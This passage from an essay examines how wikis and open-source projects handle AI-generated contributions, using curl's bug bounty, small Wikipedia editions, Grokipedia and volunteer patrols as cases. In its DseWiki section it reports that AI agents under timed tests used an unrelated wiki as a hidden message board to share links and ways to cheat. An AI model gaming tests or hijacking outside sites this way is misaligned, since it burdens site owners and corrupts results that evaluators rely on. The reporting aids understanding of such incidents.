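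Other volunteers want the AI work. Korean Wikipedia's editors built their own tool for it, and the operator of TomWikiAssist could fairly say he was giving Wikipedia articles for free. curl's maintainers asked for more of it. In late October 2026, one of them signed the project up for a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software for flaws. On 5 November, an automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) called 45 at once "a lot" but didn't complain, because curl had asked for the scan and somebody else would probably have found the same flaws.

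Anthropic had also done some of the maintainers' usual work. Each finding came with its own report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many included a suggested fix. Volunteers seem to care more about consent and this kind of preparation than about whether AI was involved. An agent's operator who asks first and supplies the evidence will probably meet much less resentment than one who does neither.

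### What happened when curl paid for reports

The obvious remedy for free-riding is to pay people. A software bug bounty, for example, pays anyone who reports a real security flaw. The curl project ran one for more than six years.

Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that the curl project was getting three or four security reports a week and had received almost 600 in all. Several of the security team's seven members usually worked on each report, for anything from hours to several days. Most reports did not identify a real security problem.

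As chatbots improved, people could produce a convincing report without finding anything. In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg went through a report in which the faulty function didn't exist and the crash record was made up. The curl project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the money had created "too strong incentives" to hunt for problems and invent them dishonestly.

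| Period | Reports | What the maintainers found |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, with the bounty | 3–4 a week | Most were not security problems |
| Early February 2026, just after it ended | Fewer | Some were still invented |
| One week in April 2026 | 7 | High quality, but only one real vulnerability |
| A week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Typically accurate; 13 confirmed vulnerabilities in hand |

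The invented reports did mostly stop. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March and says that almost every report now involves AI. But the end of the bounty probably doesn't explain all of this. AI models were improving over the same months, and curl moved its reports to another website in February and back in March (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 mentions invented reports arriving after the bounty ended, so some people had other reasons to send them.

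The workload didn't fall for long. According to *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, reports were by then arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. Ten a day is about 20 times that rate. If each report takes the team four hours in total, each of the seven members would spend two hours a week handling 3.5 reports a week. At 70 reports a week, each would spend 40 hours, which is a full-time job.

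In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says all the key maintainers are overloaded. From 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of past submissions were below high severity, so this opens most of the queue to outside help. It also relies on the public to volunteer, so the question of why they would remains.

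The maintainers can't stop reading. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that leaving real flaws unfixed because AI found them would betray curl's users. He adds, more personally, that he and a few others sell support for curl and have promised their customers secure releases. Like the haulage firm, they have enough at stake to do work that benefits everybody.

Others have had the same problem. Google paused its bounty for open-source software. The company said the vast majority of automated submissions were not valid, according to a report linked in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. In November 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has long given small rewards to readers who find mistakes in his books, temporarily stopped accepting error reports. Readers using language models were producing them faster than he could check them, according to Newsroom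 America.

### Why a reward needs a cheap check

A person will send in a doubtful report if the reward, multiplied by the chance of getting it, is more than the report costs to produce. Suppose a project pays $500 for a real flaw and a careless report has a 1% chance of being right. The report is then worth $5 on average to its sender. Nobody would spend a day writing a report for $5, but producing one with an AI model might cost only $2.

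The project would receive about 100 such reports for each real flaw. At two hours per report, it would take 200 hours of checking to find one, and that time would cost far more than the $500 reward. In earlier years, the effort of writing a report kept most of the bad ones away, so projects didn't have to screen them out themselves.

If a wiki paid patrollers $5 for each false sentence they reported, someone could have an AI model flag thousands of sentences and leave the wiki's experienced editors to check them against the sources. The scheme would work better if each report had to quote and link to the passage that contradicts the sentence, so that an editor could check the report in perhaps two minutes.

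Easy checking isn't enough by itself. curl's October reports were mostly accurate, but someone still had to decide whether each bug was a security problem, and several people running the same tools sent in duplicates. A wiki would also have to guard against people who use one account to add errors and another to collect $5 for reporting them, which could be profitable if an agent did both jobs.

Spain's canal guards avoided these problems. An open sluice is easy to see, and the farmers knew the guard and could dismiss him. A wiki could come closest to this by paying a few trusted patrollers by the hour to check samples of agents' edits. They would earn nothing extra by finding more errors, and the community could replace them. The risk is that other patrollers might wonder why they are still working for free. Gallus cites research in which small payments led to less effort than no payment.

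### Charging the operator

Someone also has to provide the money. Making the agent's operator pay would shift the costs toward the person who benefits, as Ostrom's principles recommend.

A deposit is one way to do this. The operator pays in before the agent starts, loses part of the money for each edit that patrollers show to be false, and gets the rest back after a few months. The project doesn't need to know who the operator is, because it already has the money. But the amount has to be large enough. Let k be what it costs the operator to check one edit, e the share of the agent's edits that are wrong, and d the share of wrong edits that patrollers catch. If the operator's own check would find every error, checking pays only when the penalty F for each proven error satisfies

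F > k / (e × d)

If a check costs 30 cents and patrollers catch a quarter of the errors, the penalty per proven error would have to exceed $20 before checking saved money for the operator of the agent that gets 6% of towns wrong. With a $5 penalty and 600 edits, the operator would expect to lose $45 for nine proven errors, while checking everything would cost $180, so leaving the errors to volunteers would be cheaper. For an agent that is wrong only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $120. Penalties this large would deter hobbyists, and they would need a fair appeal process because the project gains money whenever it rules against an operator.

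A reputation system is free to join, which suits hobbyists and small projects. New agents could start with a low limit, such as 20 edits a day, which would rise as patrollers checked their edits and found them sound. X adjusts its AI writers' limits in a similar way. But an agent's record can be misleading if it moves to a new account, changes models or makes errors that nobody notices.

With a fee, the operator pays for every edit, good or bad. At 20 cents an edit, 600 edits would bring in $120, which would pay for ten hours of checking at $12 an hour. That is enough time to read the sources for 20 randomly chosen edits at half an hour each. The fee is the only one of these proposals that pays for looking at edits nobody has complained about. But it gives operators no reason to be careful unless it goes up when the sample contains errors. Some operators may also feel that paying entitles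 them to be careless.

All of these schemes give operators a reason to leave the label off, so they too would need penalties for hiding an agent, and probably help from the developers.

### A trial that would separate them

When operators apply to run an agent, a wiki could randomly assign each one to a deposit, a reputation limit, a fee or the existing rules. Reviewers would then check a random sample of edits from each group, including edits that patrollers had already reverted, without knowing which group an edit came from.

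The proposals should produce different results. A deposit should reduce errors from the first day, but mostly the kinds that patrollers are good at catching. If operators under a deposit make fewer mistakes in population figures but just as many unsupported claims, they are responding to the risk of getting caught. A reputation limit should make little difference to accuracy at first, and more as operators build a record worth protecting. A flat fee should leave the error rate about the same but raise the share of errors that somebody finds.

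To tell an error rate of 3% from one of 6% reliably, reviewers would need to check about 750 edits from each group. At half an hour per edit, the four groups would take 1,500 hours, and more if each operator's edits tend to share the same faults. Starting with facts that a program can compare with an official table would reduce the reviewers' hours to almost none. Reviewers could then check a smaller sample of prose, though they could detect only a larger difference in error rates that way.

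The trial should also count the operators who drop out and the unlabelled agents that patrollers find. A deposit that halves the error rate among operators who pay it would not be worth adopting if most of the others kept editing in secret.

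## What happens where no community has a stake?

Deposits, fees and awards do little for a wiki with nobody to check its edits. Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap are unusual in having thousands of regular contributors. Anyone can set up a wiki in an afternoon, and many stay open to edits long after their founders lose interest.

Even a project with plenty of users can lack patrollers. OpenWrt, free software for internet routers, has a busy forum where users help each other. In a thread there called *Wiki vandalism?*, one user says somebody restored an old version of a document and then added "a lot of AI hallucinations". The user blames the lack of moderation and says "no-one wants to be a moderator". They had suggested notifying a document's original author of each change and accepting the change if the author didn't answer within a time limit. This would protect documents whose authors still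 read their messages, but if the author has left, every bad edit would go through. Rejecting unanswered edits would be safer for those documents, but would also throw away good corrections.

### DseWiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki about programming. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. It still had a moderator and was open to edits.

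AI agents began posting lists of links on the wiki on 24 May 2026, according to a timeline by Simon Willison, a programmer who turned the published data into a searchable database. The agents were taking timed tests that involved looking things up on the web. They used the wiki as a message board to exchange links and ways to cheat.

The moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, took them for spam and removed them. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, or roughly 1,860 a day. Before that, the wiki had received about two edits a year.

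According to Business Today (2026), the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, which took tens of hours in total. Over five days in the second half of June, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, so the wiki gained a net total of around 1,500 unwanted pages.

If the total was 30 hours, the moderator gave about 43 minutes an evening. Deleting 100 pages in that time leaves 26 seconds for each. At that rate, keeping up with 400 would have taken nearly three hours every evening. By the load formula, the load was about 4, even though recognising the bad pages took almost no thought. A command that removed everything from a group of accounts at once could have brought the load below 1.

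The agents stopped editing before the moderator caught up. Business Today dates the last edits to 22 June, but Willison's timeline has some as late as 1–2 July, so a few may have come after most of the editing had ended. The clean-up continued for about five weeks after 22 June.

OpenAI probably ended the activity, though the evidence is indirect. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that researchers who later investigated found the activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to known OpenAI addresses visited the wiki. The researchers inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down, but the tests might also have been due to finish around then. OpenAI has not said when it first knew.

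The public found out about two months later. In late August, researchers looking for unauthorised agent behaviour came across the edits, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. Reuters reported the story in early September. OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" on 5 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report about the wiki, but would not tell journalists when the report arrived.

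The researchers had good clues that the agents were OpenAI's. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses heavily. Neither clue is proof, because anyone can choose a name and many companies use Azure. OpenAI's acknowledgement made the attribution much firmer.

This moderator did what patrollers are supposed to do and noticed the first posts fairly quickly, within nine days. But the moderator of a dormant wiki has no other patrollers or administrators to call on, and this one had little reason to suspect that the spam was part of a company's test, since spammers also use well-known names.

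The deletions also destroyed evidence of much of the agents' activity before the researchers arrived. The researchers published only a redacted version of their findings because the server logs exposed network addresses. A moderator facing a similar flood would do better to save a private copy of the pages and logs before deleting anything. A host of many wikis could do this automatically whenever someone deletes more than a few dozen pages in a day.

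The flood did little harm to readers because DseWiki had hardly any. More of the harm fell on people with no connection to the site, such as anyone who relied on the results of the tests. These people couldn't see the problem, and the person who could had little stake in most of its consequences.

### Small wikis in Scots, Greenlandic and Chinese

Some wikis have one or two active editors but almost no readers able to correct them. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on Scots Wikipedia, about a third of the total. The teenager had started at age 12, had become an administrator, and often just gave English sentences Scots spellings or swapped in words from an online dictionary.

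This went on for about seven years, although well over a million people in Scotland speak Scots. Nearly all of them also read English and can use the much larger English Wikipedia, so few had any reason to open the Scots edition. Those who did may have assumed that the odd wording came from another dialect. Nobody had asked Scots speakers to check the articles, but once the story was public, they organised sessions to repair them.

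Greenlandic Wikipedia had even fewer people to call on, since only about 57,000 people speak the language. People who didn't know Greenlandic had written nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles, many of them with machine translation. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic and ran the site almost alone, deleted most of the content and eventually asked for the edition to close. Wikimedia's language committee, the volunteers who decide which languages get their own wiki, agreed in 2025, noting that AI tools had frequently produced nonsense.

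Bad text in a small language can do damage beyond the wiki. Developers train translation software on whatever text they can find, and for some languages much of it comes from Wikipedia. If that text is poor machine translation, the software may learn its mistakes, and well-meaning outsiders may then use it to write more articles. A mangled sentence that a patroller misses makes up a much larger share of the available training text in Greenlandic than in English, which has billions of good sentences.

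Chinese Wikipedia is a large project, but it lacked editors who knew medieval Russian history. Between 2012 and 2022, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on the subject, inventing battles, nobles and a great silver mine. Other editors admired the work. The hoax was discovered when a Chinese novelist, Yifan, became curious about the mine and Russian speakers checked the references. Zhemao later apologised and said she couldn't read the scholarship in its original languages, so she had used a translation tool and filled the gaps from her imagination.

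Her method was a slow, manual version of what an unreliable chatbot does, and it worked for a decade on a site with thousands of active editors. A wiki's total number of editors is therefore a poor measure of how well they watch any particular topic. A better measure would be the number who could check a given article and have a reason to open it, which may have been zero for Chinese-language articles on medieval Russian mining.

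Problems can also spread across many small wikis without looking serious on any of them. *The article in the most languages* (Grnrchst, 2025), published in *The Signpost*, examined a biography of David Woodard, a relatively obscure artist. By late 2024 Woodard had articles in more Wikipedia languages than any other subject, including any country, and the number reached 335. Each edition contained one short article about a real person, which a local patroller would have had no reason to question. The pattern was obvious only to someone who compared the editions, and hardly anyone noticed it. After Grnrchst investigated, volunteers working across the wikis cut the number to 20 in about a month.

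An AI agent could produce the same pattern much faster, and without intending to promote anyone. If an operator asked it to translate one article into 300 languages, each wiki would receive a single edit. Per-account edit limits would have no effect, since most wikis apply them separately.

### When the community is the problem

Croatian Wikipedia's main problem was the stable group of experienced editors who watched it closely. A 2021 Wikimedia Foundation review found that a group of administrators had held undue control of the site from at least 2011 to 2020. They slanted articles towards their nationalist politics, for example by playing down the crimes of Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War, and blocked editors who objected. In 2013, Croatia's education minister warned pupils not to rely on the site.

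Such a wiki might score very well on the usual measures of patrolling, because administrators who revert every edit they dislike will have a very short reversal time and no backlog. They might have removed an AI agent's accurate, well-sourced account of a wartime camp within minutes and recorded it as vandalism, but they would have left in place any edits that repeated their version of history.

The Croatian case shows the risk of judging an agent only by how often a community reverts its edits, since reverts measure agreement with whoever is watching. As a check, editors from other language editions could review a sample of both the reverted and the accepted edits, together with the sources. If they disagreed with the local decisions far more often on politics than on chemistry, the local revert rate would be a poor guide to the agent's accuracy.

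| Wiki | What happened | How long it lasted | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | Agents made more than 15,000 edits | Five to six weeks | Independent researchers |
| Scots | One non-speaker wrote about a third of the articles | About 7 years | A Reddit user |
| Greenlandic | Non-speakers relied on machine translation | Years | Its own administrator |
| Chinese | One editor invented more than 200 articles | About 10 years | A novelist |
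| Croatian | Administrators slanted articles | About 10 years | Dissenting editors and the press |

Outsiders played a large part in exposing most of these cases.

### Knowledge bases without contributors

Some knowledge bases have no contributor community by design. A company might let AI agents write its internal documentation from emails, contracts and meeting notes, and let other agents use it to answer customers' questions. Suppose one page lists the return period as 14 days when the contract allows 30. The agents could refuse valid returns from 300 customers before anyone looks at the page.

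The company does have a stake, since it may have to compensate those customers. But the customers can't see the page, and the employees who handle complaints may not know which page an agent used. No common procedure exists for reporting these errors. A complaint might go to customer service, the IT department or whoever set up the agent, and it may end with a refund for one customer while the page stays wrong.

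Companies can create a stake by making a named person responsible for each page. Guru, a commercial product for company documentation, lets a company assign an expert to each page and reminds that person to confirm it at set intervals. Checking 2,000 pages every three months, at five minutes each, takes about 670 hours a year, or a third of a full-time job. This works for pages that change slowly. But a confirmation should lapse as soon as an agent rewrites the page, so a company whose agents rewrite many pages daily would soon have another backlog.

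Reports are easier to get from the agents that read the pages. An agent answering a customer may see both the page and that customer's contract, and could flag that one gives 14 days and the other 30. This would catch contradictions, but it wouldn't help where the page is the agent's only source. Each complaint should at least record which page and version the agent relied on, so that someone can correct the page.

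Grokipedia is a public encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. The chatbot Grok wrote or adapted them. Readers can't edit the articles, but since November 2025 they have been able to mark a passage, explain what is wrong and give a source. Grok then decides whether to change the article.

The advantages of this arrangement are that readers don't need to know wiki rules and software can answer any number of suggestions without building up a backlog. But the model that judges a reported error is the same kind that made it, so both may share a misconception. Grokipedia's readers also have no way to overrule Grok together comparable to Wikipedia's, where a reader who disagrees with a revert can bring in other editors, who may side with the reader.

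Repeated submissions are another problem. Suppose Grok accepts 20% of false suggestions and each attempt is independent. Someone who submits the same false claim in five different wordings would then have about a 67% chance of getting it into an article (1 − 0.8⁵). A human patroller would probably recognise the claim by the third attempt and report the account. To do the same, an AI reviewer needs a record of earlier suggestions and a rule for using it.

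Researchers could test the system by submitting 100 true corrections and 100 plausible but false ones, immediately reversing any false ones that Grok accepts. Since a reversal also depends on Grok, xAI would ideally run the test on a private copy. A high acceptance rate for true corrections would mean little unless Grok also rejected most of the false ones.

### Closing a wiki to edits

The simplest way to protect a dormant wiki is to make it read-only, like the wiki for the Python programming language. Making DseWiki read-only would have prevented about two ordinary edits a year, at its earlier rate, and saved the moderator tens of hours of deleting.

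People can still read the pages of a closed wiki but can't correct them. That matters little for a discussion of programming from 2005, as long as a notice gives the date. It matters more for installation instructions that could damage a device if someone follows them with newer software. An archive can reduce the problem if it provides an email address for reporting serious errors and someone reads the emails.

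Closing a wiki to edits works poorly when people still use it occasionally. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Students need to write on such a site during term. The edits came between May and July, so closing the wiki for the summer might have prevented some of them, but not those made before the holidays.

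A less drastic rule could close a wiki automatically when it suddenly receives far more edits than normal. At its recent rate before the June flood, DseWiki would have taken about 25 years to receive 50 edits. If the limit for a dormant wiki were 50 edits a day, the agents would have reached it in about 40 minutes at the pace of the flood. The moderator could then have looked at those edits and decided whether to reopen the site.

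The rule would not have stopped Zhemao or the 30 edits spread over two months. It would also let a vandal deliberately close a wiki by making 50 silly edits, though that is a small drawback for a site with two real edits a year. On a wiki with daily contributors, the host would need a higher limit or a rule that blocked only new accounts.

The closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia shows that closing a site can be responsible even when people value it. A small encyclopedia with false statements may harm a language more than having none, particularly if translation software is trained on it. But closure also removes a place where speakers might have gathered later. Wikimedia's Incubator site keeps that option open by letting people develop new or closed language editions.

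### The Small Wiki Monitoring Team

Wikimedia's Small Wiki Monitoring Team has long watched over hundreds of sites with too few patrollers of their own. Its members use software that gathers edits by new and unregistered users on these sites into a single feed. Some members can quickly revert edits on any of the wikis. Global sysops, a smaller group, can delete pages and block accounts on sites with few active administrators. Editors from across the projects also elect stewards, who can lock an account everywhere.

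A single feed covering many wikis makes better use of volunteers' time. If 300 wikis each receive three suspicious edits a day, checking them locally would take 300 volunteers, each logging in daily to find three edits. Two or three roving patrollers could check all 900 in two and a half hours of combined work, at ten seconds per edit.

A roving patroller can spot an obscenity or a blanked page in ten seconds, even in a language they can't read, but that isn't long enough to tell whether a Greenlandic sentence makes sense. The problems on Scots Wikipedia would have been even harder to catch, because the author was a trusted administrator and a feed of newcomers' edits would leave his out. Roving patrols therefore work best against the most obvious damage, and need to find a speaker of the language or a specialist for everything else.

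Such a team would have noticed a flood like DseWiki's within hours. But DseWiki isn't a Wikimedia site, so the team had no feed from it and couldn't delete anything there. The team depends on one host, one set of software and accounts that work on every wiki. Independent wikis share none of these. Companies that host thousands of wikis could copy the arrangement most easily, since they already control the accounts and the logs.

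### The Swarmchasers

A looser kind of patrol appeared within hours of the Reuters story. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the Nightingale collective's data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for similar traces, such as odd account names and repeated phrases. It found sites missing from the collective's report. He belongs to the Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who look for agents' activity across the web.

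Axios reported that the group had traced likely activity to at least 14 websites within about a week. The Nightingale collective added ten sites to its own report. On 9 September Nolan reported at least 12 additional sites, and a day later Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, reported more than 20, including link-shortening services at several universities and RubyGems, a library of software packages. These figures overlap and are based on different counting rules, so adding them would exaggerate the total.

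Most of the finds were small, often a handful of posts. Cornelißen reports that Reuters reviewed the findings of six researchers and groups and described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. Much of the reported behaviour lacks independent confirmation, and at the time of Axios' report nobody had traced most of the new sites to a particular company. The volunteers could read an agent's posts but could not see who was running it.

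The group's later report, *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), was more detailed. Published on 14 October 2026, it described a large group of agents running on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. From 28 September to 8 October, these agents tried to answer everyday questions about places in China, and most of their attempts failed. The report appeared six days after the period it covers, compared with about two months for DseWiki. But these agents were looking up map data, so the report is little evidence of how quickly the volunteers would notice false edits to a wiki.

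The same report shows why an agent's description of itself is weak evidence of who made it. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, but Eicher and colleagues thought this was likely a mistake. They relied more on technical traces, which were consistent with the systems behind Tencent's own Hunyuan models but did not rule out other explanations. A patrol that blamed Anthropic because of the name would probably have complained to the wrong company.

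The Swarmchasers also depend on what websites happen to make public. One researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found part of the activity on a statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The chemistry wiki kept a visible history. If a site keeps its logs private, or its owner has already deleted the posts, outside volunteers may find nothing. More sites may hide their logs after this publicity, because public logs can expose private details about visitors. A site could help researchers without exposing anyone by publishing only the number of edits and new accounts each day.

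Searching for known phrases has a similar limit. It finds agents that resemble those on DseWiki and may miss others that behave differently. The volunteers also can't revert an edit or block an account on somebody else's site. They have to find the owner, who may no longer read email.

### Estimating what the searches miss

Two groups searching independently could estimate how many affected sites neither has found. Suppose the first group finds 10 sites, the second finds 14, and 7 appear on both lists. The second group has found 7 of the first group's 10, so it seems to find about 70% of affected sites. If its 14 are 70% of the total, there are about 20 sites. Together the groups have found 17, which leaves about three undiscovered.

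Biologists use this method to count fish by catching, marking and releasing some of them. It assumes that the searches are independent and that every site is equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds for the Swarmchasers and the Nightingale collective. The volunteers started from the collective's data, and both groups can find sites with public histories more easily than those without. Their lists would therefore overlap more than two independent lists would, making the estimate of undiscovered sites too low.

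A random sample would be more reliable. Researchers could pick 400 dormant wikis from hosts' directories and read every edit since May 2026. If they found agents' edits on 20 wikis and the volunteers had already reported two of those, the patrol's coverage would be around 10%. That figure would be rough because the numbers are small, but researchers could still tell whether the patrol finds closer to a tenth of the cases or most of them.

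### Paying people to check

Paid reviewers could provide the regular attention that volunteers may not. One person who spent two minutes a week on each dormant wiki's recent edits could cover 1,200 wikis in a 40-hour week. At $25 an hour, that would cost $52,000 a year, or about $43 per wiki. The reviewer would notice a flood of edits or a page of nonsense within a week, but wouldn't have time to check facts.

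The owner of a wiki that gets two edits a year probably wouldn't pay $43 to protect it. A hosting company might, because a flood on one site can slow the others on the same servers. AI companies could also pay, since their agents create some of the work. But reviewers shouldn't depend on the goodwill of a company whose agents they report. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside groups investigating OpenAI face this problem, because the company controls their access. A fund with several contributors would make it harder for one company to punish reviewers for an awkward report.

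For small languages, money would be better spent on paying speakers. Someone who can't read Greenlandic would not have discovered in two minutes a week that Canada's population was wrong. A Greenlandic teacher paid for an afternoon a month might have, and could also have corrected the text.

### Whether a roving patrol lasts

The Swarmchasers were only three months old in December 2026. Volunteers had strong reasons to join in September, when several journalists were waiting to write about each find. The hundredth unused wiki full of test links will attract much less attention. Ostrom's monitors kept monitoring partly because they lived beside the canal and needed its water. Volunteers who check strangers' websites are motivated only by curiosity, reputation or concern about AI.

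The example of the Small Wiki Monitoring Team suggests that people will do such work for years if they have a shared feed, recognised roles and the power to fix what they find. The Swarmchasers have little of this, but hosting companies could provide some of it. A company might give a few trusted volunteers a private feed of unusual activity and let them freeze a wiki for a day while someone contacts the owner.

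The number of finds is a poor measure of whether the patrol is surviving. It could fall because agents have stopped misbehaving, because they have become harder to recognise, or because volunteers have left. More informative measures would be how many people carry out at least ten searches a month and what share of the searches the three busiest do. If 30 people were still searching in September 2027, and at least a third had joined since the first wave of publicity, the patrol would have shown that it can replace those who leave. If three people were doing 90% of the searches, the patrol could stop if one of them left.

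The group could also plant harmless, clearly documented test edits on a few dormant wikis, with their owners' permission, and record how long volunteers take to report them. The test should run in a month without a major news story. The volunteers would need to log failed searches as well as successful ones so that such months can be compared.
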